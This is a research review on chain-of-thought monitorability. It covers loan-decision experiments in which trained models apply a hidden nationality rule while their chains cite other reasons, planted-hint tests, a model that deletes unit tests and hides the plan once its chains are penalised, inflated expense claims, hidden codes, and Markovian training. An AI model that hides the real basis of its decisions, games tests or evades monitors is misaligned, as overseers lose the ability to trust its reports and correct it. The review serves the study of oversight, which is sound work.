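In November 2026, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They found that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any training beyond text prediction) is associated with better reasoning without a chain. Some architecture changes also improve this ability. They describe the ability to reason without a chain as an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model, but they expect chains to become harder to use for monitoring as models get more intelligent.

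The link with perplexity makes sense because text often gives a result without the working. To predict "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication before it writes the next token. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of a strong correlation and asks all leading developers to publish the figures for their models, as OpenAI has done.

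The perplexity of OpenAI's models has recently been falling much faster than before. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, released the measurements and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed them for METR. The measurements cover 13 models released since 2022, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself went from falling about 2% a year to falling about 14%. This suggests that the models' ability to solve problems without a chain may now be growing faster, though it doesn't measure how many more problems they can solve.

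OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to fit this pattern. The online essay *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra can do much more without a reasoning chain than an earlier model, Sol. According to press reports that draganover cites, Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces each token. This design would give the model more steps of internal computation per token.

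The UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Their conclusion covers more than reliance on chains, because monitorability is the extent to which monitors can catch a system misbehaving, and monitors check its actions as well as its reasoning (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

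However, a model that can solve a task without a chain may still use one. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found a task on which larger models relied on their chains more. Four letters start in four numbered boxes, and the model must track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing down the full arrangement after each swap. Xin changed one of the written arrangements and let the model continue.

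Suppose the boxes hold A, B, C and D, and the problem is to swap boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3. The correct arrangements are BACD and then BCAD. If Xin changes BACD to DACB, a model that relies on its chain will finish with DCAB. A model that has tracked the letters internally can still finish with BCAD.

The results below are for the fully trained Qwen3 models with extended reasoning mode switched off. The last two columns show accuracy without a chain, where guessing would score 4.2%.

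| Parameters | Edits followed | Correct without a chain, 2 swaps | Correct without a chain, 4 or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 17.8% | 8.7% | 4.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 85.4% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| 4 billion | 91.3% | 46.3% | 4.8% |
| 8 billion | 94.1% | 44.7% | 5.1% |
| 14 billion | 99.6% | 58.3% | 3.9% |

Reliance also rose with size in Gemma and Llama models. Part of the rise reflects competence, since a model that can't track swaps can't carry an edit forward. Xin therefore also did a count limited to problems where the model's steps were correct up to the edit. Among the capable models, reliance still increased with size, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

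These results are compatible with those of Lanham and colleagues. The chain can be redundant when a problem is easy enough to solve internally, but a model has to write out the steps when there are more than it can do internally. None of Xin's models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, could track four swaps without a chain. The two-swap column shows that models can do more steps internally as they improve, and Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually.

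Reliance on the chain had not yet fallen in the largest Qwen model, which failed to follow about 7 of 1,800 edits to its chain. Since 300 of those edits were on two-swap problems, the model must have followed at least 97% of the edits on that type of problem, although it could solve 58% of such problems without a chain.

The models in the ReasoningGym experiments behaved differently, perhaps because of their training. Xin's models saw only three worked examples of the box task before each problem, in a format that called for every step. Yu and colleagues gave theirs thousands of problems of one kind and rewarded only the answer. Once a model can answer equally well after any chain, that reward no longer favours a useful chain over an empty one. If stronger models can solve more problems without the chain, rewarding only the answer will leave the chain's content unconstrained on more problems.

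Some tasks will remain too long for this, but even a chain that the model needs may be uninformative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. One of the tasks was a difficult medical diagnosis task for which the models needed a chain. The patient's sex strongly influenced their diagnoses, but their chains almost never mentioned that influence. Cutting such a chain could greatly change the diagnosis, so the chain could score well on causal importance while leaving out something a doctor would want to know.

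## Loan decisions and planted hints: chains that omit the deciding fact

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, tested for omissions like the one in those medical diagnoses. They rewarded a model for deciding loan applications by a simple hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, then checked whether the rule appeared in its chains as the reason. The model learned the nationality rule almost perfectly, but nationality never appeared in its chains as a reason.

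### The loan experiment

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. Each application was for a $5,000 loan and listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. Most applicants earned slightly more or slightly less than they spent. The prompt instructed the model to act as a loan officer, judge whether the applicant was likely to repay, and write out its reasoning before making a recommendation. The prompt did not mention the rule.

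A correct recommendation earned 2 points, and the model could earn 1 more for using the right format and giving a valid answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The training also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.04, 40 times the weight DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. This strong penalty probably helped keep the wording ordinary.

The model learned the nationality rule within about 150 training steps and followed it about 99.5% of the time on 2,000 new applications. GPT-4o-mini checked whether each chain mentioned nationality and whether it used nationality to justify the recommendation. The share of chains that mentioned nationality rose only from 42.8% before training to 43.9% afterwards, and most of these mentions were in an opening summary of the application.

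The reasons the chains did give changed with the applicant's nationality. In one pair of applications, both describe a 65-year-old administrator whose expenses exceed his income by $1,090, and they differ only in the word "Canadian" or "American". For the Canadian, the chain calls the deficit a minor concern and the loan small compared with his income, and the model approves the loan. For the American, the chain calls the same deficit a sign of financial strain and the same loan a significant portion of his income, and the model rejects it. Either chain would look sensible to someone who had not seen the other.

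Chat models may avoid citing nationality because it is an improper ground for refusing a loan. Arditi and colleagues therefore tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned all of these rules except one that approved only people whose highest qualification was a high school degree, which it learned partly. Most chains still left out the deciding attribute, even when it was an acceptable one to cite, such as occupation. The clear exception was the rule that approved applicants with positive net income, which the chains often cited.

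The opposite rule, which approved only applicants with a deficit, exposed a weakness in the grading. The judge often counted the chains under this rule as using net income. They did discuss it, but they described a $90 surplus as dangerously small and a $940 deficit as insignificant. A judge that reads one chain at a time can't detect this inconsistency. Arditi and colleagues think their figures probably overstate how faithful the chains were.

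### How training keeps text that does nothing

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), an essay that builds on the loan experiment, attributes the omission to the way reinforcement learning strengthens a rewarded response as a whole, including any useless text. The essay compares such text to vestigial organs, which evolution leaves in place after they have lost their use. For the nationality rule, the process would go as follows:

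1. Before training, the model approves some Canadians and rejects some Americans by chance. Its chains discuss income and job security, and nationality may have played no part in its decisions.
2. These responses earn the reward, so training reinforces their text, including the remarks about job security.
3. Training also strengthens any connection between nationality and the recommendation. The model can state this connection in the chain, or it can apply it internally when it writes the answer.
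4. If a chain does state the rule, the right answer will probably follow. Early in training, such chains therefore earn more than others and become more common.
5. Once the model can apply the rule internally, a chain about job security earns as much as one that states the rule. Training then has no reason to favour the honest chain, and the mixture of chains stays roughly as it is.

The final mixture depends on which ability develops faster. For nationality, honest chains had little chance of becoming common because, as Arditi and colleagues point out, training can't reinforce a statement the model never writes.

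In an OpenAI experiment that the essay discusses, a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests, and under outcome rewards its chains openly stated the plan to do so. The essay suggests that a model is most likely to delete tests after writing that it will, so the honest text was there to reinforce from the start. When the researchers penalized chains that mentioned the trick, the model wrote long apparent attempts at the problem, ended with a vague phrase, and deleted the tests anyway. According to the essay, the long attempt was no longer useful to the model but had accompanied successful responses throughout training.

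The loan data support this emphasis on correlation. For each rule, Arditi and colleagues measured how strongly a chain's use of the deciding attribute correlated with a correct answer before training. Training tended to make chains use the attribute more often where the correlation was positive and less often where it was negative. But these changes were small compared with the change in the model's decisions.

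An invented example shows how the same chains can fare under opposite rules. Of 100 responses from the untrained model, 40 give net income as the reason and usually approve people with a surplus. The remaining 60 give other reasons.

| Hidden rule | Correct among the 40 that cite net income | Correct among the other 60 | Share of correct responses that cite net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if there is a surplus | 30 | 27 | 53% |
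| Approve if there is a deficit | 10 | 33 | 23% |

If training kept only the correct responses, the share that cite net income would rise from 40% to 53% under the sensible rule and fall to 23% under the counterintuitive one. The 33 correct responses in the last row may have been right by luck, but training would still reinforce their stated reasons.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that changes of this kind follow the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes under natural selection. For a trait that someone can read off the text, such as citing net income, the equation is

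$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here s is a response's score for the trait, T is the model's average score, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies the probability of that response. The earlier formula for legibility under a posterior update is a special case. With the sensible rule, ω is 1/0.57 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The covariance is then 0.13, which matches the rise from 40% to 53%.

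The covariance is zero in two relevant cases. If no chain gives nationality as the reason, s is 0 for every response and the trait can't spread. If chains that state the rule gain no more probability than chains that don't, the average also doesn't change, as in the last step of the essay's account. But the equation only accounts for changes between two versions of a model. Soubki and colleagues note that forecasting a whole training run would need further assumptions, because the relationship between a trait and the reward can change as the model learns.

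### Whether the loan chains affected the decision

If the chains were vestigial, the trained model should do about as well without them. Andy Arditi tested this prediction for the essay by forcing the model to give its recommendation immediately. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 73.6% with the original prompt, and to 81.3% with a prompt that asked only for a recommendation. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* interprets this as confirming that the model could work out the answer internally most of the time, and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format.

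Guessing would score about 50%, which makes these figures less impressive. If the model applied the rule in some cases and guessed in the rest, 81.3% accuracy means it applied the rule about 63% of the time, and 73.6% means about 47%. A fairer test would train a copy of the model to answer with no chain from the start, as Yu and colleagues did for their puzzles.

Another test suggests that the model did use its chains. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose chains did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the application, kept the old chain, and had the model make a new recommendation. A model that ignored its chain and followed the rule would have changed nearly all of its recommendations, but about 85% stayed the same. At a reader's suggestion, Arditi also ran two versions that let the model add to the chain before it answered.

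| Chain kept after switching the nationality | Recommendations that stayed the same |
|---|---|
| The whole chain, with no more reasoning allowed | about 85% |
| The whole chain, with more reasoning allowed | 75% |
| The first half, with more reasoning allowed | about 37% |

The reader who suggested letting the model continue had an explanation that fits both tests. In this account, the model decides from the nationality, writes excuses for the decision, and then reads the decision back from the excuses, because that is easier than finding one important word in the application. The reader expected this habit to fade with longer training or more varied data, because the word in the application is always reliable and the excuses sometimes aren't. Arditi agreed that the chain stores a decision already made, but replied that the team wanted to know how models learn when nobody discourages them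 from using it this way.

Another reader pointed out that many chains end with a verdict, such as that the applicant is likely to repay on time. Such a verdict almost determines the recommendation, so the 85% figure is weak evidence about whether the earlier sentences matter. The half-chain test is better evidence. If the first half had no influence, the model would have written a new ending to suit the new nationality and changed nearly every recommendation. More than a third stayed the same, so the first half must have had some influence.

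"Post-hoc excuse" is therefore an incomplete description of the loan chains. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* finds that unfaithful chains in general are often not purely after-the-fact rationalizations. It also suggests that chains omit hidden influences because statements in a chain usually serve some purpose, and mentioning the influence may not help the model. In the loan chains, nationality seems to have pushed many small judgements, such as whether a deficit of $1,090 was serious, in one direction.

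Whether this counts as a hidden code depends partly on the definition. The loan task comes from Farquhar and colleagues, whose model first rewrote each application without the nationality and then decided from the rewritten version. The model learned to describe applicants of one nationality favourably and those of the other unfavourably. Arditi and colleagues see a similar encoding in their own chains. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that the chains don't hide any reasoning, and that a marker of this sort is internal reasoning with an extra step. The tests are compatible with both descriptions. The slant of a loan chain can pass on the decision, but there is no sign that it contains any further reasoning.

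### Whether a length penalty would remove the useless text

One commenter doubted that useless text would survive if developers penalized long chains, rewarded only the outcome, and tested the model on the kind of problem it had trained on. The commenter thought the essay's examples involved either unfamiliar tests or training that also put pressure on the chain. Models such as R1 might write too much simply because their training had no length penalty.

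The essay's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove the useless text, but the reward would then no longer depend only on the outcome. The loan chains were about 300 tokens long, so a penalty of 0.002 points per token would subtract 0.6 points for each chain. Dropping the chain would at first lower accuracy from 99.5% to 81.3%, which reduces the average reward by only 0.36 points if a correct answer earns 2. The model would therefore get a higher reward by omitting the chain, even before it had practised answering directly. On a task where the model could only guess without its chain, accuracy would fall to 50% and the average reward would drop by 0.99 points, so keeping the chain would give the higher reward.

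The author's main reservation was that an empty chain gives a reader no information, whereas a vestigial one at least shows how the model would once have thought about the application. The author also worried that a length penalty would encourage the model to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, and suggested that paraphrasing each sentence during training might prevent this.

Others disagreed about the effect on hidden codes. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo opposed rewarding brevity because a model that learns to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden argued that a longer chain has more room for a code, since each word needs to carry less of the message. No experiment in this exchange tested either claim.

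Chains can also shrink without a length penalty, as they did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' runs on long proofs. This fits the essay's general account, in which training reinforces whatever accompanies reward. But it limits the claim that useless text stays by default, since the text stays only if shorter chains don't get more reward.

A second objection was that many real problems are too long to solve internally. A commenter gave the example of a proof that takes 20 lines to write out. The author replied that a model might learn to do five lines' worth of work in one internal pass and still write all 20 lines, so only part of the chain would be useful.

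Another commenter described a small experiment that rewarded a model more for larger expense claims and penalised it if its chain openly planned to lie. The model learned to write innocent chains and then inflate the amounts, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted the chain. But the commenter had not managed to produce dishonest behaviour that both needed planning and escaped the monitor. The loan rules are equally simple, so neither experiment shows how complicated a strategy can become before a model has to write it down.

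### Planted hints and the early plateau

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* applies the same account to a 2025 Anthropic study that used the planted-hint test. A model answered multiple-choice questions with the expected answer leaked into its prompt, and in its chains it made up other reasons for choosing that answer. Outcome-reward training slightly raised the share of chains that mentioned the leaked answer, but the share soon levelled off.

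According to the essay, chains that mention the hint should at first lead to the hinted answer more reliably than chains that don't, so training makes them more common. As the model gets better at using the hint internally, this advantage disappears and the share of chains that mention the hint stops rising. The plateau fits this explanation but can't confirm it alone. A direct test would measure how often the model chooses the hinted answer without a chain throughout training, and check whether mentions stop increasing when that rate reaches the rate for chains that mention the hint.

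The monitoring scores that Xiong and colleagues measured in 2026 also rose early and then roughly levelled off, though perhaps for a different reason.

Soubki and colleagues tracked how a model learns to follow hints. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic questions with four answer options. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. In some runs, each question included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the hints were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. Other runs had no hints.

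The researchers then gave each trained model 512 questions with wrong hints and recorded how often it changed its answer to match the hint. By the end, models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint, while the hints had almost no effect in the other runs. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the models learned to follow hints only when doing so was clearly better than guessing. The Price equation's estimate of the total change, averaged over repeated runs, was within 0.033 of the measured change.

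These models answered with a single letter and wrote no chain, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have mentioned using the hint. It does show that following a hint and mentioning it need to be measured separately. Following a hint can earn a reward directly, but mentioning it earns nothing extra unless the mention makes the model more likely to follow it.

In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used reinforcement learning to train a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to exploit hints while inventing plausible reasoning. The model answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, but its reasoning never mentioned them, so it was readable but not faithful. The result shows that even a small model can learn this behaviour. Because Singhal and Kumar trained for it deliberately, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces it.

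Models also leave out reasons when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used pairs of questions that make the same comparison in both directions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They classed the answers as unfaithful in 16.3% of pairs for Claude Sonnet 3.7, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek R1. Those models are now old, and the rates can't be compared directly with scores from planted-hint tests.

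If honest statements fail to spread because models never write them, one remedy is to teach models to write them first. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed fine-tuning a model, before reinforcement learning, to acknowledge when a cue in the prompt has influenced it. Reinforcement learning can then reinforce these admissions. The essay's account suggests that the other difficulty remains, since a model that can use the cue silently may still earn just as much reward without the admission.

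Developers would also benefit from knowing which part of training makes a given omission more common. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with numbers and to help developers correct the cause of an unwanted trait. The essay on vestigial reasoning is a qualitative argument about why certain chains accompanied reward, and it does not measure how much each pressure contributed.

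### Fluent text with a missing reason

In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways a chain can mislead a monitor. A model may write a justification for an answer it has already chosen, hide information in text that looks ordinary, or reason internally while the chain contains something else. The loan chains have some features of all three, which may be why researchers described the same outputs so differently.

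All of these faults can occur without language drift. A legibility grader would probably give the loan chains the top score, and they contain no strange wording like o3's "marinade" to alert a reader. Keeping the wording close to ordinary usage would not restore the missing reason either. The starting model already wrote fluent chains about income and job security, so a KL penalty would, if anything, help preserve them after nationality began to decide the outcome.

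Comparing cases reveals the omission. Switching one attribute showed that the model's reasoning treated the same $1,090 deficit in two incompatible ways, and Arditi and colleagues note that simple statistics on the model's decisions would also reveal the bias. A bank that tracked approval rates by nationality would find that almost every Canadian got a loan and almost no American did. But the bank would have to know to check nationality. A loan application in this experiment has only seven attributes, whereas a long document or programming task has far too many to switch one by one.

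## Markovian training: answering from the chain alone

A model that can still see the question when it answers doesn't need its chain. The loan model could take the nationality straight from the application, and the ReasoningGym models could work from the puzzle, whatever their chains contained. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) prevented this by removing the question once the model has written its chain, so the model has to predict the answer from the chain alone. They call the method Markovian because in a Markov process the next step depends only on the present state, and here the chain is the whole state.

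The probability of a correct answer becomes

$$\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid z)$$

where p(y|z) replaces the usual p(y|x,z). This is the objective of the French–English–German translators, with one model now doing both jobs.

### What hiding the question changes

Invented probabilities for the pen question show which chains lose reward.

| Chain | Probability of 8, question visible | Probability of 8, question hidden |
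|---|---|---|
| Chain B, "4 pens cost 12 dollars" | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Clara, "4 pens cost 12 dollars, and 20 − 12 = 8" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Victor, "vq12 rr8" | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ignatius, who ignores his chain | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| "The answer is 8" | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Chain B does worse because it never mentions the 20-dollar note. Ignatius is left guessing. Victor's code and the bare answer are unaffected.

A bound from information theory makes the case of Ignatius general. For any model that sees only the chain,

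$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(y\mid z)]\ \le\ -H(Y)+I(Y;Z)$$

Here H(Y) is the entropy of the answers, or the uncertainty about them before seeing anything, and I(Y;Z) is the information the chains carry about them. If the answers are spread evenly over 100 numbers, H(Y) is ln 100, or 4.61, so a model that ignores its chains averages −4.61 at best. If the model can also see the question, the limit is 0 even with an empty chain, because the question determines the answer.

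Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026), in *Reasoning as Compression*, call this second route to the answer the "Attention–Markov Incompatibility". They respond in the opposite way, by leaving the question in view and training the model to write chains that supply only what the question doesn't already give it. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for each token. The penalty is larger for tokens to which a separate language model assigns low probability. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains became about 24% shorter, and its average accuracy on mathematics rose by 1.5 points. Shorter chains save computation, but a reader may no longer see steps that the model could do internally.

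*RLP* (2025) also keeps the context visible. It rewards a chain by how much it raises the log-probability of the next word in ordinary text, compared with a prediction made without a chain. If a model can already answer the pen question with probability 0.99, no chain can gain more than 0.01 under such a reward. If the question is hidden, a chain that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.99 gains 4.6, so training rewards useful chains even when the sum is easy.

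### The training loop

In the version that Viteri and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, a training step goes as follows:

1. The model reads one question several times and samples a different chain each time, up to a fixed length (100 tokens for GSM8K).
2. The same model reads each chain without the question and assigns the reference answer a log-probability, rᵢ.
3. A frozen copy of the starting model writes one chain for the same question and scores the answer from it. Training subtracts this score, b, from each rᵢ.
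4. Training subtracts the average of the results and divides by their standard deviation, which gives each chain its advantage.
5. The update makes chains with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. It also includes the answer term and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, with the frozen model as the reference.

The frozen model's score is the same for every chain in the batch, so it cancels in the fourth step:

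$$A_i=\frac{(r_i-b)-\operatorname{mean}(r-b)}{\operatorname{std}(r-b)}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the batch contains Clara's chain, chain B and the muddled chain A, with answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.01. Their advantages are +1.32, −0.23 and −1.09 for any value of b. Subtracting b gives researchers a measure of progress, but in this version of the algorithm it doesn't affect what the model learns, and the pressure on the chain comes from hiding the question.

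### Accuracy with and without the question

For comparison, Viteri and colleagues trained a second copy of Llama 3.1 8B with the same settings, but kept the question in its context while it answered. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions (it is unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles), MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects, and SVAMP contains short word problems. The arithmetic task is to add 15 numbers.

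| Dataset | Before training | Question visible | Question hidden | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% | −6.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% | +1.3 |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% | −13.2 |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | +1.0 |
| Average | 19.2% | 70.2% | 66.6% | −3.6 |

Viteri and colleagues put the average drop in score at 3 to 4 points. Most of that comes from MMLU, where hiding the question lowered the score by 13 points. The average drop over the other four datasets is only 1.2 points, and the differences on ARC-Challenge, SVAMP and arithmetic are within the margin of error.

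The paper does not explain the MMLU result. 150 tokens may be too few to pass on everything the answer needs from a long exam question and its options, although 50 were enough for the multiple-choice questions in ARC-Challenge. Scores also varied with the details of training. A hidden-question variant trained without a normalization step scored 62.8% on MMLU, and one trained without the answer term scored 62.2% on GSM8K, almost the same as the copy that could see the question. Hiding the question may therefore lower scores less than the table suggests. But choosing the best variant for each dataset favours the hidden-question method, because the copy that could see the question had only one set of training settings.

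The large gains over the untrained model came partly from better reasoning and partly from learning to finish within the token limit. In a published example about frogs, the untrained model sets up the equation 10x = 120 and stops there. In another, it fills its 150 tokens with general advice on addition and never adds any numbers. Training did not always succeed. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K but only from 0.0% to 0.5% on the 15-number sums.

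### Damaging the chain

To measure causal reliance, the researchers damaged both copies' chains by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the hidden-question copy lost than the other copy did.

| Dataset | Average over all kinds of damage | Replaced digits only |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25.0 | −0.4 |
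| SVAMP | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| GSM8K | 5.3 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Arithmetic | −1.5 | −4.3 |

Part of this difference follows from the design. When all of the chain is gone, the hidden-question copy has no input left to use, while the other copy still has the question, so lighter damage is a better test. On a separate task, continuing Wikipedia articles, damaging 20% of the chain lowered the hidden-context copy's log-probability by 0.24 more than the other copy's, and damaging all of it lowered it by 0.98 more.

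The strongest evidence for the method comes from ARC-Challenge, where hiding the question made the answers depend much more on the chain without reducing accuracy. In arithmetic, hiding the question did not change how much the answers depended on the chain. Both copies lost about half of their correct answers when 20% of the chain's characters were changed, so even the copy that was given the question had learned to use its running totals.

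Replacing digits is the most relevant kind of damage for a mathematical chain, but on GSM8K it affected the two copies almost equally. Either both relied on the numbers in their chains or neither did, and a difference between two losses can't show which.

### Whether other models can use the chains

A private code should be useless to a model that did not learn it. Viteri and colleagues therefore gave Llama's GSM8K chains to three other models (Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2) and measured the probability each assigned to the right answer. All three models' scores rose along with Llama's own during training. The researchers argue that GPT-2, a 2019 model far smaller than Llama, could not decode a sophisticated hidden message.

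This is good evidence that Llama did not become Victor. It is weaker evidence that the reasoning steps help, because the chains state their answers. The trained model's frog chain ends "Therefore, the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds than the smallest frog", so GPT-2 only needs to copy the 108. The untrained model's chain for the same question contains no answer to copy. So all the models' scores would rise as Llama learned to finish its chains, even if the earlier steps didn't help them. The transfer test would be much more informative if the answers were deleted first, as Yu and colleagues did in their sufficiency test.

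Successful transfer also doesn't rule out extra content that the second model ignores. After reaching the right total, 761, one of Llama's arithmetic chains continues "Spoiler: to solve the problem, just add continuously". This is harmless, but it shows that text with no apparent use can remain in a chain that other models can read.

The Wikipedia task has no short answer that the chain could simply state. The model reads 200 tokens of an article, writes a chain of up to 50, and must predict the next 100. Chains that Mistral wrote for this task also became more useful to Llama over training. In the published example, the trained model's chain briefly restates the article's main content, whereas the untrained model's chain comments on the article's formal style. The constraint evidently encourages readable summaries, which are not chains of reasoning.

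### A model that already knows the answer

Viteri and colleagues claim only that the chain is sufficient for the answer. They acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. The second pass would still read the answer from the chain, and the process would meet every structural requirement.

On the Wikipedia task, the chain is too short to hold the text the model has to predict. On the question sets, the answer takes up a few tokens of a chain that may have 50 to 150, so nothing in the structure prevents the model from simply writing it down. For these tasks, the researchers rely on the model's limited computation. The model does a fixed amount of processing per token, so it can't solve a hard problem while reading it and has to work through the steps in the chain.

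How far this argument holds depends on the model and the problem. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters had settled on an answer before writing their chains. They tried to predict each model's eventual yes-or-no answer from its internal activity just before the chain began. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the predictor ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where chains improved the models' accuracy most. Both results fit the computation argument, which applies to hard problems but not to easy ones.

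Cox and colleagues then pushed the model's internal activity towards the wrong answer as it wrote. Some chains kept their true premises but ended in a conclusion that did not follow. Others invented support for the new answer, such as the claim that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. The push continued while the model gave its answer, so it may have partly influenced the answer directly. Hiding the question would probably discourage the chains with mismatched conclusions, since a reader of the chain alone would get conflicting signals. It would not discourage invented premises that support the expected answer. In one reasoning model, Cox and colleagues could predict the answer with some success but could rarely change it.

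The strongest models can now do school mathematics without writing out their reasoning. *Think Fast*, a collection of tasks for measuring this ability, includes GSM1K, a set of problems similar to GSM8K. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that GPT-5.5 solved 84% of GSM1K with no chain and GPT-6 Astra solved 97%. If a developer applied Markovian training to Astra on problems like these, the limit on what it can compute without a chain would give almost no assurance that the written steps had produced the answer.

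Harder problems still exceed the limit. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without*, Subramani asked the model which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra was right every time without a chain. When the question described Belgrade as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, accuracy fell to 70%. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, accuracy fell to 20%.

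Another result weakens the argument even for problems that need more computation. Appending the numbers from 1 to 500 to a question, with no reasoning, raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 points, from 77%. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found no such benefit from rows of dots. If a model can use meaningless tokens as extra time to compute, a chain could consist of filler followed by the answer. That chain alone would be enough to produce the answer, even for a second model.

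### Bottlenecks in older models

Researchers met the same difficulty in systems where a selector picks words from a text and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) notes that people often treated the chosen words as the explanation because the predictor received only those words, although nobody could see why the selector had chosen them.

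Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe two ways such an explanation can mislead. In one, the "Trojan explanation", the selection carries a code. For example, highlighting words near the beginning of a review might mean "positive" and words near the end "negative", whatever the words are. To see whether this could happen, they tried to predict several systems' decisions from only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system on film reviews, their predictions were right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, though this doesn't prove that the system's predictor used it.

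With a "dominant selector", the first step makes the decision and then passes on other words that will lead the second step, the predictor, to agree. Farquhar and colleagues' model, which slanted its rewritten loan applications by nationality, worked much like this. A bottleneck guarantees that the reader sees everything the second step received, but the reason for the decision can still lie in the first step, which in Markovian training is the model's reading of the question.

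### What keeps the chain readable

Removing the question doesn't change Victor's score, so the structure does not protect against private codes. The translators had the same structure, and their English still drifted. Readability in Markovian training has to come from the starting model and the KL penalty. Viteri and colleagues credit the penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient training, but they did not report a run without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown.

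The penalty's weight of 0.1 is 100 times the 0.001 in DeepSeek's training, but the fourth step of the loop divides the scores by their standard deviation, σ, so the effective weight on the original scale of log-probabilities is 0.1 × σ. In the earlier calculation, the unreadable chain overtook the readable one once the weight fell below about 0.028, which happens here when σ is below about 0.28. If most chains lead to the right answer with similar confidence, as they may late in training, σ is small and the penalty could be too weak to stop slow drift.

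### Required but interchangeable chains

Wei, Jiang and colleagues (October 2026) argued in *CALR* that reasoning and answering remain uncoupled under any training objective that lets the model see the question when it answers. One part of such training may shape what the chain contains, and another rewards the answer, but neither requires the model to use the chain's content to answer. Their systems reason in continuous vectors, so this is evidence about the objective and not about the legibility of text.

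They tested two existing systems that reason in images of text compressed into vectors or codes. In the first, deleting or scrambling the vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%, but swapping in the vectors from a different problem left it at 42%. The model needed vectors in that position, but they didn't have to come from the problem it was solving. In the second system, a decoder could recover intermediate reasoning from the codes, yet deleting them lowered accuracy only from 53% to 51%.

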